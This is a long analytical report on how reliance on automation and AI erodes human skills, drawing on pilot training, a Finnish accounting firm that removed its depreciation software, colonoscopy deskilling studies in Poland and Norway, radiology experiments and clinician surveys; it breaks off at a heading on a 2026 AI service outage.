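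The FAA went further in November 2013 with a rule requiring simulator training in recovering from stalls, coping with unreliable airspeed, and flying arrivals and departures by hand. Airlines did not have to comply until 2019. Leonidov writes that training in preventing and recovering from loss of control has been mandatory since then, but that regulators still do not require pilots to practise manual flying more often than at their annual checks. Those checks usually include only short periods of hand-flying within a larger exercise, and examiners do not consistently grade it separately.

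In 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA could not tell whether pilots were keeping their skills. Senior officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and none specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying in initial simulator training.

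The FAA also didn't know whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand-flying. Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely if ever flew in them. A pilot who conducts official evaluations said most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A check that permits this can confirm that a pilot uses the automation well while barely testing how well they fly by hand.

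The auditors recommended that the FAA set standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 rule, but did not explain how it knew that the rule required enough practice. The auditors therefore left the recommendation open.

French inspectors had faced a similar difficulty. They carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated some 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew what an inspector wanted to see. None of the inspections revealed the two co-pilots' weakness in manual flying. Air France had found in an internal safety review that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills.

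### Whether training works

Practice can improve pilots' performance on the task they practise. In Gray's A-10 experiment, pilots crashed far less often by the end of 24 simulator flights. It is less clear whether practice helps with an unexpected failure. The inspector general's audit describes a 2013 NASA study that tested airline pilots on abnormal events, both in the predictable form used in training and in less predictable conditions. The researchers concluded that what pilots learn from predictable exercises may not carry over well to real flights.

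Leonidov gives a more favourable account, citing research in which realistic practice with automation failures helped pilots maintain their manual skills. But one of the works cited for this, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, is an argument rather than a trial of pilot training. Leonidov also proposes a programme of simulator sessions and hand-flying on suitable passenger flights. The proposal is based on a literature review, informal discussions with instructors and a mathematical model, but Leonidov did not compare pilots who followed the programme with pilots who did not.

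Accident figures are also inconclusive. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which commercial jets went out of control in flight. Investigators mentioned poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs in 41 of them (56 percent). This broad category does not separate pilots who had lost a skill from those who had never learned it. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of declining manual skill on accidents is hard to isolate. Judging the training that became mandatory in 2019 would also require comparing accident rates before and after, and allowing for changes in aircraft and other safety measures.

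To decide how often pilots should practise, Leonidov models forgetting as

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

where R(0) is the pilot's initial skill, R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets the minimum acceptable level at 80 percent of the initial skill, and takes from Casner and colleagues a 30 percent decline in cognitive skill over four months. On those figures λ is about 0.089 a month, and a pilot would reach the minimum after two and a half months.

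But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on a single day, so they did not measure any such decline. The 30 percent in their paper is the share of the variation in navigation errors that mind-wandering accounted for, and the four months come from the 1971 experiment. Pilots may well need to practise every two or three months, but this calculation does not establish it. To find the right interval, researchers would have to test the same pilots after different periods without practice, using unexpected failures.

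## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015 an accounting company in Finland with nearly 1,000 employees removed the program that automated its fixed-asset accounting. The program still worked, but managers wanted all their accounting on one standard system, and they expected the accountants to do by hand whatever the new system could not. But experienced accountants no longer knew how to do parts of the task. Errors reached clients, and the company had to hire the maker of the discarded program to correct them. About two years passed before the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

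*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers found the case by accident. In November 2016 they were interviewing the company's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. By 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the company, two at the program's maker and one at the national association of accounting firms. They call the company AccComp and use false names for the staff. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), described the case after the first 18 interviews.

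The two papers differ on how long AccComp used the program. The 2018 paper gives "over a decade", with a timeline that starts in 2005, while the 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Seven years is more credible because the 2023 paper also describes the system AccComp used before 2008 and the team leader who managed the change, and by then the researchers had gone back to ask staff about the program's introduction.

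### Two sets of depreciation

A fixed asset is something a business buys to use for several years, such as a machine or a building. The business spreads the cost over those years, and each year's share is called depreciation. In its own accounts, a Finnish company calculates depreciation using a plan based on how long it expects to use the asset. It calculates depreciation separately for tax, where it can deduct up to 25 percent a year of the part of a machine's cost not yet deducted, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*.

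Suppose a company buys a machine for €64,000, plans to use it for eight years and claims the full tax deduction each year.

| Year | Planned depreciation | Tax depreciation | Difference this year | Accumulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €16,000 | +€8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €12,000 | +€4,000 | €12,000 |
| 3 | €8,000 | €9,000 | +€1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | €6,750 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

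The accountant also has to enter the difference in the books because, as the accounting firm Azets explains, a company cannot deduct more for tax than it has recorded as an expense. The accumulated difference grows for three years. In the fourth year, the planned depreciation is larger than the tax depreciation, so the accountant has to start reducing the accumulated difference. If nobody makes these entries for the first two years, the records for this one machine are wrong by €12,000.

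Real cases are harder because, for tax, a company adds all its machinery together, so every new purchase changes the calculation, and buildings have their own limits of 4 or 7 percent. If planned depreciation exceeds the tax limit and there is no accumulated difference left to reduce, the company can put the unused deduction "on a shelf" and claim it later. The accountant tracks these amounts each year on a separate form, the Finnish Tax Administration's *Specification of Unused Tax Depreciation* (2026). The law and the tax office's instructions offer little practical guidance on this, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, so accountants learn mostly by doing it.

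AccComp's program did nearly all of this work. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated both kinds of depreciation, recorded the difference and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed.

### What went wrong after the switch

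Before the change, the accountants told managers which features they wanted in the new system. They did not know everything the old program did, so they could not give a complete list. One of them recalled in the 2018 paper that the project left out what people had been calling a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

The accountants now had to manage depreciation in Excel, and nobody allocated the differences for two years. The mistake was discovered when clients and the tax office asked why figures in the balance sheets did not match. The papers are inconsistent about the timing. The first questions seem to have come some months after the switch, while one accountant remembered noticing the missing allocations only after a year.

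AccComp had depended on a single employee, the program's "key user", to attend outside courses and keep colleagues up to date. The key user disliked the decision to remove the program and left soon afterwards. The program's maker then sent consultants, who used a spreadsheet to trace the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed that AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions. The papers give no figure for the cost, but AccComp's reputation also suffered with at least one client, which asked how it could trust the firm's figures now. Clients had presumably taken AccComp's competence for granted before. Gan and Gan cite a model by Bauer (2026) in which the skill a firm keeps, together with its liability for mistakes, can signal to clients that it is competent.

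AccComp was free to choose the date of the switch, so it could have tested its staff first. Its accountants could have prepared a few clients' reports by hand while the program was still running and compared them with the program's versions. They would probably have noticed the missing allocations in the first comparison.

### How reliance weakened the skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern from the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". Someone has a problem that can be cured slowly, but they use a quick remedy that relieves the symptom. They then stop working on the cure and come to need the remedy more. The researchers' example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping better.

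At AccComp the symptom was that fixed-asset accounting was slow and unpleasant. An accountant can relieve it by doing the work attentively, because with practice it becomes easier, but that takes time. The program relieved it at once. Using the program did not itself destroy any skill. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the harm came from complacency, the assumption that all was well and needed no further thought. The full loop is

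more reliance → more complacency → less attention → less skill → a harder task → more reliance.

Complacency reduced the accountants' attention in three ways. They stopped following what the program was doing. It could explain its calculations at the press of a key, but they rarely used this feature, and one said that "surely you give up thinking about things for yourself". They also stopped keeping up with the law. One stopped paying attention during internal training because the program would handle any changes. And they stopped checking the results, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office sent a question, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer into the reply.

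A second loop involved the company's management. The program saved time, so the department performed well, and managers had no obvious reason to insist on training. Only the key user had to attend outside courses. Other accountants could go if they wished, and nobody tested their skills.

The interviews give the least support to the last step of the first loop, in which a harder task leads to more reliance. While the program ran, the accountants already relied on it for almost everything, and none of them felt the task becoming harder. The effect appeared only after the switch, when they pleaded with managers to automate the work again. The step may matter more where people can choose each day whether to use automation. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) describes such a cycle among pilots, who lose confidence when they rarely fly by hand and so use the automation more.

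The program's explanations could have helped the accountants follow the calculations, but the researchers think they also reassured people that they could look up the answer if they ever needed it. A company that buys an explainable system should therefore check whether anyone reads the explanations.

### Why nobody noticed the loss

An accountant who is losing a skill would normally work more slowly, make more mistakes and receive more questions from the tax office. The program prevented all three. Its reports were correct whether or not the person submitting them understood them, and questions from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. Auditors had no complaints either. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues quote the head of the department, an expert in the task, as saying that when accountants had to explain where a number in a tax report came from, they answered that it came from the program's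 report.

Managers could also look at job titles. The lead researcher told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the company removed the program because it expected fixed-asset accountants to be able to do fixed-asset accounting. That was reasonable, but the accountants had been doing a different job for seven years.

A laboratory experiment shows that people's performance with AI help can mislead an observer about how well they will work alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Participants first worked alone. In a 20-minute middle stage, about two-thirds of them could give up a few points for hints from a simulated AI that was always right. Then everyone worked alone again. The researchers used each person's speed in the middle stage to predict their speed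 in the last one. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute for people who had taken hints, and too low by 0.15 for the others.

These differences are modest next to the final averages of 3.42 and 3.86 objects a minute. Participants chose whether to take hints, so weaker solvers may have taken more of them. People in every condition improved over the session, so the experiment is about slower learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. It does support the narrower point that a manager cannot judge how well people work without software from what they produce with it.

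Workers may be unable to judge how much skill they have lost. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with an unrestricted language model later did worse without it, but did not realise this.

### Relearning

AccComp's accountants rebuilt the skill partly from the program itself. They could still open old client records in an offline version, and they exported its spreadsheets to work out how the program had calculated the figures. They studied its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for the next person. The company ran workshops on example cases and sent accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, and attendance is now compulsory.

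Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw a clear upward trend by mid-2017, roughly two years after the switch. This does not establish full recovery, and nobody tested the accountants at either point. The company then began to automate the repetitive parts of the task again. The head of the department also wanted the team to solve problems itself and turn to its leader only as a last resort.

Two years seems long for people who had once known the work, but they may have lost the skill early. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* fits a curve to the combined results of 53 studies of disused skills. On that curve, half of the eventual loss of cognitive skill happens in about 48 days, compared with about 106 days for physical skill. If this applied to the accountants, nearly all the loss from disuse would have happened in the first year, and running the program for ten years instead of seven would make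 little difference to any one accountant's skill. The extra years would still matter to the company, because each year the law changes again and more of the staff have never learned the manual method.

Left to themselves, the accountants would probably not have gone back to manual work. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a group of workers who either use AI or rely on their own skill, and who tend to copy colleagues who do better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth b. Experts take up AI once b is greater than 1. But when everyone has been using it for so long that their skill is gone, a worker who gives it up starts from almost nothing. After a time t their skill is

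s(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the speed of relearning. They have to become worth copying before they give in and return to AI. With Lambiotte's standard settings, the group goes back to unaided work only if b falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. AI would thus have to become far worse than an expert before anyone's example spread. The speed at which people lost the skill does not affect this threshold at all.

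AccComp's managers took that choice away by at first refusing the accountants' pleas for automation, because they felt that the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. The interviews suggest that this worked, though the team leader recalled "really excruciating times". Lambiotte's result also suggests spending money on keeping old records, written methods and someone who can teach, since these will help a company relearn faster even if they cannot slow the loss of knowledge.

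Because skill is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers look for warning signs of inattention by asking whether staff know what the system is doing, keep up with the rules and check the results. Two of the researchers, interviewed by Athow (2025) in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*, also suggest workshops on unusual cases, regular audits in which staff must justify a result, and training with the automation switched off, which is a form of withdrawal drill. Nobody has yet tested whether these measures preserve skill. While the program was running, AccComp offered explanations, training and access to an expert, but it did not require the accountants to use them.

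### How far the case can be trusted

The study covers only one firm, AccComp, and the researchers arrived after the program had gone, so they had to rely on what people remembered about their own skills. Only four employees had first-hand experience of the loss, and they disliked the removal, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work had become. The researchers tried to limit this problem by not mentioning skill erosion until an interviewee did, and the accounts broadly agreed.

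Some of the difficulty came from workload, because calculating depreciation by hand is slow even for an expert. One accountant, who had mainly done general accounting, now spent most of the time on fixed assets. In the coverage formula, output per person (h) would have fallen on the day of the switch even if nobody had forgotten anything.

Part of the skill gap was also never-skilling, meaning that the skill was never learned. The 2018 paper notes that one of the two central accountants had not done the task before the program arrived, and so had no manual skill to lose. The same accountant admitted that the team had not known about some of the program's steps. The 2023 paper treats failure to develop a skill as a kind of skill erosion, which makes the case look more like forgetting than it was.

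The missing allocations are the strongest evidence, since clients and the tax office noticed the consequences and outside consultants had to correct them. They show that the department as a whole no longer knew every step of its own process, but not how much any individual had forgotten. The researchers later presented their model to four people at two other companies, who found it convincing. This makes it plausible that other firms have the same problem, but it does not test the model.

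It is also unclear whether AccComp would have been better off keeping the skill. The program saved it seven years of tedious work, and nobody has compared that saving with the cost of the errors and retraining. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard. A company could reasonably let the skill lapse if it planned to keep the program, or a similar one, permanently. AccComp's mistake was to switch off the software after letting the skill lapse.

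### Which parts carry over to AI

The program followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the usual sense. Much of the mechanism should still apply to AI, because it depends on what people stop doing and not on how the software works. An accountant who accepts a language model's answer practises no more than one who accepted the program's report. Wu and colleagues found that people's improvement was related to the share of time they spent working on the puzzle alone before asking for help, and not to the number of hints they took once the analysis allowed for initial ability and effort. The closest measurement from professional work with AI is a fall in experienced doctors' detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent when they worked without it. That measurement is disputed, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains.

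The loss of skill should also be invisible at firms that use AI in accounting. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, researchers have found no meaningful change in the likelihood of financial restatements (corrections of serious errors in published accounts) at these firms. That is good news about the quality of assisted work, but it doesn't show what the same accountants could do without AI. AccComp's reports were also fine for as long as its program was running.

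The program's reliability is less likely to carry over to language models. AccComp's accountants became so complacent because their program was almost never wrong. A language model that makes visible mistakes may keep its users more alert, much as Bainbridge thought frequent alarms kept operators in practice, but only if those users can recognise a mistake. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business found that senior accountants tend to step in when an AI system's confidence drops, while junior staff are more likely to accept its output even when it is marked as uncertain. The juniors are therefore exposed to more errors than AccComp's accountants were, and may learn just as little. As models become more accurate, the seniors will also have fewer occasions to step in.

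Relearning could be harder after a firm has used AI. AccComp's accountants could work backwards from old files because the program applied the same rules every time. A language model's past answers are useful as examples, but they may not follow a consistent method that staff could copy into a spreadsheet. Jędrzejka's *The AI paradox* connects this lack of transparency with the automation of the basic tasks through which accountants develop judgement, although the argument rests on a literature review, not new data. Staff may also need their old skills while the firm is still using an AI service, because the supplier can replace the model. Joona Ruissalo, one of the AccComp researchers, told Athow that a prompt that has worked for a long time may then stop working.

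AccComp was also lucky that its software supplier specialised in fixed assets and employed consultants who could do the work by hand. A company that uses a general-purpose AI model for the same task could probably switch to a competitor's model, so it might never have to go back to manual work. If it did, its AI supplier would be unlikely to employ anyone who could fill in a Finnish depreciation form.

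## Doctors working without AI after getting used to it

Nobody tested AccComp's accountants before or after they lost their software, but doctors who perform colonoscopies are easier to study because clinics routinely record how often they find growths. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced an AI aid. After the doctors began using the aid on some days, they found such growths in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. A larger Norwegian trial found no clear change after doctors stopped using a similar aid. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and neither shows whether the Polish doctors had lost a skill or were just looking less carefully.

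### Colonoscopy and the AI aid

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent cancer.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so clinics use the rate to measure quality. The US target is 35 percent (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

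The AI aid analyses the camera picture during the examination and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The German system tested in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* draws a blue square around it. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp. The aid can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose the whole lining, including the parts hidden behind folds.

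Doctors usually find more adenomas with the aid on. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 percent with the aid and 36.7 percent without it. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection also rose at 42 US veterans' facilities that received the aid. But the highly experienced doctors in the German trial gained nothing from it, and Zhou's unit at Stanford stopped using it after a three-month trial showed no improvement. Many of the additional adenomas detected are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the aid prevents cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

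### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics that introduced the AI aid in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the aid arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the aid arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

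Before the aid arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69).

The rate fell at all four clinics, but by very different amounts.

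| Clinic | Before the aid arrived | Afterwards, with the aid off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique, interviewed in UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concluded that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high rate in one quarter probably had some luck, and its next rate is likely to be closer to average. This could explain why rates fell most at clinics 1 and 3, but it does not explain the overall fall, because the researchers did not choose the clinics for their high rates.

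A change in the patients could explain the overall fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the aid. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than those the clinics saw first. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

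The results from days when the aid was on are also consistent with a change in the patients. The detection rate on those days was 25.3 percent, below the original 28.4 percent. In the trials that Zhou cites, the aid raised detection by about a fifth, so the same doctors with similar patients should have reached about 34 percent. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without the aid, as happened here.

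Another result weakly supports the same conclusion. If the doctors were overlooking more adenomas, they should also have found fewer in each patient who had any. The average number found in these patients hardly changed, at 1.91 before and 1.92 after, but its margin of error of about a third of an adenoma either way is wide enough to hide a decline.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the aid's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may have been used to the aid and performed worse than usual without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used the aid before. Zhou also notes that the Polish study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

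### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

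Instead of measuring the adenoma detection rate, the trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger. Norway's national register already collects this figure, which does not require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
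| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate of finding polyps barely changed in any phase. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the aid. After it was removed, their odds of finding one were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03) when the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Their average rate still showed over half of the gain, but that average was higher because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The odds ratio is not adjusted for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make a polyp more likely.

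The less experienced doctors therefore do not appear to have learned much from the aid. A clinic that judged them by the middle phase would have overestimated how well they work alone. An editorial on the veterans' study, described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, also raised the worry that the aid could hide trainees' weaknesses until someone removes it.

The trial is less reassuring about trainees than it looks. The last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and new doctors normally improve in that time, so ordinary learning might have hidden it if the aid had held them back. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had the aid.

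Results also varied between individuals. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often after the AI aid was removed than before it was introduced, and three found them more often. One doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 percent. Another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent, but the 27.7 percent figure comes from only 47 procedures. Changes of this size can easily arise by chance when each doctor does one or two hundred colonoscopies.

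### Why the results may differ

Chance could account for much of the gap. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3 percent, that interval covers a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so a moderate fall would fit both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time.

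The Polish rate also includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one leaves out polyps that looked smaller than 5 millimetres. Doctors used to the aid may mainly miss tiny adenomas, and the Norwegian trial would not have detected that. The Polish results fit this explanation, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was stable (0.062 before and 0.063 after) and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Siddique finds the cancer figures somewhat reassuring, since cancers and large polyps are easier to see. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that a 6-point fall in the detection rate may do less harm than it sounds.

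Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up altogether. The researchers suggest that doctors perform worse while they are still used to having help, and recover once they stop using it altogether. If so, detection would be worst during a short outage and would recover after permanent removal. The trial could easily have missed a brief decline, because the main results treat each phase as a whole and, among the experienced doctors, the last phase came about four months after the middle one on average.

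A Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed the aid in half of its examination rooms, so its 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without it over the same period, as the Polish doctors did. Over three years, their detection rate without the aid did not decline, and it improved among those who started with a rate of at least 25 percent.

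The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this robust evidence, although it acknowledges that the team included developers of the aid. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and every doctor in the study had access to the aid. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the same journal, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without the aid. The letter suggests that the aid distracts doctors with trivial growths. But nobody assigned patients to rooms at random, so the difference could also arise if more of the seriously ill patients went to the rooms without the aid.

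Longer exposure does not explain the difference between Poland and Norway. The experienced Norwegian doctors did an average of 181 colonoscopies each with the aid, while the Polish doctors did about 39 each in the period studied, not counting procedures the researchers left out. How much the doctors relied on the aid may matter more, because doctors who pay little attention to its marks lose little when it is removed. The experienced Norwegians found no more with the aid than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to use it.

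### Lost skill or reduced effort

If the fall in the Polish study was real, forgetting is an unlikely cause. The doctors had practised for decades, and they were still using their skills every week, doing almost half of the procedures in the study without the aid. The accountants at AccComp, by contrast, had stopped doing their task by hand altogether, and pilots too lose the skills they never use.

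Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the aid lose some motivation and focus without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen while the aid was on, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. A doctor who has learned to wait for the aid to mark something with a box may keep waiting when the aid is off. But neither experiment followed doctors after the aid was removed.

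A third possibility is that the doctors had shifted their effort to other parts of their work. In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this skill reallocation. When the aid reliably detects polyps, a doctor may focus less on each frame and more on exposing the lining or deciding what to do about a polyp. The letter's authors argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the aid is missing or wrong.

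Researchers could separate these explanations with a few additional measurements:

- They could show the doctors recorded colonoscopies as a test. Doctors who find as many adenomas as they used to, when they know someone is checking, still have the skill.
- They could record withdrawal time and eye movements on days without the aid. Hurried withdrawals or a narrower search would point to reduced effort.
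- They could follow detection day by day after removing the aid. Effort can return as soon as a doctor decides to concentrate, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

All of this would require a fair comparison of patients. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. In their reply to the letters, they describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say that researchers still have to determine whether the effect is real.

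What a clinic should do depends on the explanation. A reminder at the start of an outage and regular feedback on unaided results might be enough if doctors are only looking less carefully, but if they have lost skill, they need to practise before an outage. In a letter published beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never learn to search the lining systematically. They recommend regular sessions with the aid off, a form of withdrawal drill. Nobody has shown that such sessions work. Mori said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

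### Radiology

There is less evidence on how well radiologists work after losing AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of AI and doctors' diagnostic work. The search found only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study, that directly measured how well doctors worked unaided after using AI. The review includes no test of radiologists who had to give up an AI system, but it is not exhaustive, since it misses the Norwegian and Japanese studies.

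The radiology experiments in the review tested what happens when AI is available but wrong. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In another, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cases that included cancers the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity to those cancers was 71 percent working alone and 39 percent with the AI.

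Both experiments included far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But downtime procedures offer little protection against the kind of failure these experiments describe, because staff follow them only when they know the system is down. If the AI is running but misses a cancer, readers don't know that they need to work without it, and they may do worse than if they had no AI.

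If a screening programme loses its AI, a shortage of staff may be a bigger problem than a loss of skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram. It also cut the reading workload by 44 percent. If a programme reduced its staff by the same proportion and then lost the AI, the remaining radiologists could read only 56 percent of the usual mammograms twice, even if they were as skilled as before. They could read all of them once, but without a second reader's check.

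### What clinicians say they fear

Surveys show that many clinicians expect AI to weaken their profession's skills. These are opinions and do not measure what anyone can still do.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* asked 1,163 US doctors about loss of skill, and 88 percent were at least mildly concerned. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about students and trainees, but only 28 percent about themselves. The gap may be reasonable, because experienced doctors have already learned what trainees might never learn. It may also reflect overconfidence, since people often judge their own decline poorly. Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, 35 percent were worried about themselves, compared with 21 percent of those with over thirty years.

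Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* gives higher figures, with 77 percent of doctors and 70 percent of nurses concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The company sells information products to hospitals. It also asked a different question from the AMA, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. They asked about institutions as well as individuals. Seventy-four percent of the specialists feared their institutions would become fragile if AI was unavailable or malfunctioned, and 70 percent supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI. Most of these specialists have little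 AI in their work so far, so their answers are predictions. The researchers invited people through professional networks, and those with strong views may have been more willing to reply.

Some senior doctors doubt that every old skill is worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a debate among American health leaders. Eric Poon of Duke Health said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that hospitals need to decide which skills to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

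Chehade's example supports letting a skill go once something better has replaced it as the fallback. That support is weaker if the replacement depends on the equipment that has failed. Colonoscopy is in a better position than keyhole surgery was, because a doctor without the AI aid can still do the whole examination, though they will probably miss some adenomas.

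## Offices and software teams when an AI service stops

General AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude failed repeatedly in 2026, usually for a few hours, and on 3 September three of the largest failed on the same morning. An office that loses its chatbot is better placed than a hospital that loses its records, because staff can still open their files and much of their work can wait a few hours. No one seems to have measured how much work customers got done during these failures. The best evidence on how people manage without AI, from small studies and a national ban in 2023, suggests that experienced staff can cope with a short outage, but that people who used AI when they first did a task may not have learned to do it without help.

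### The Claude outage of 2 March 2026

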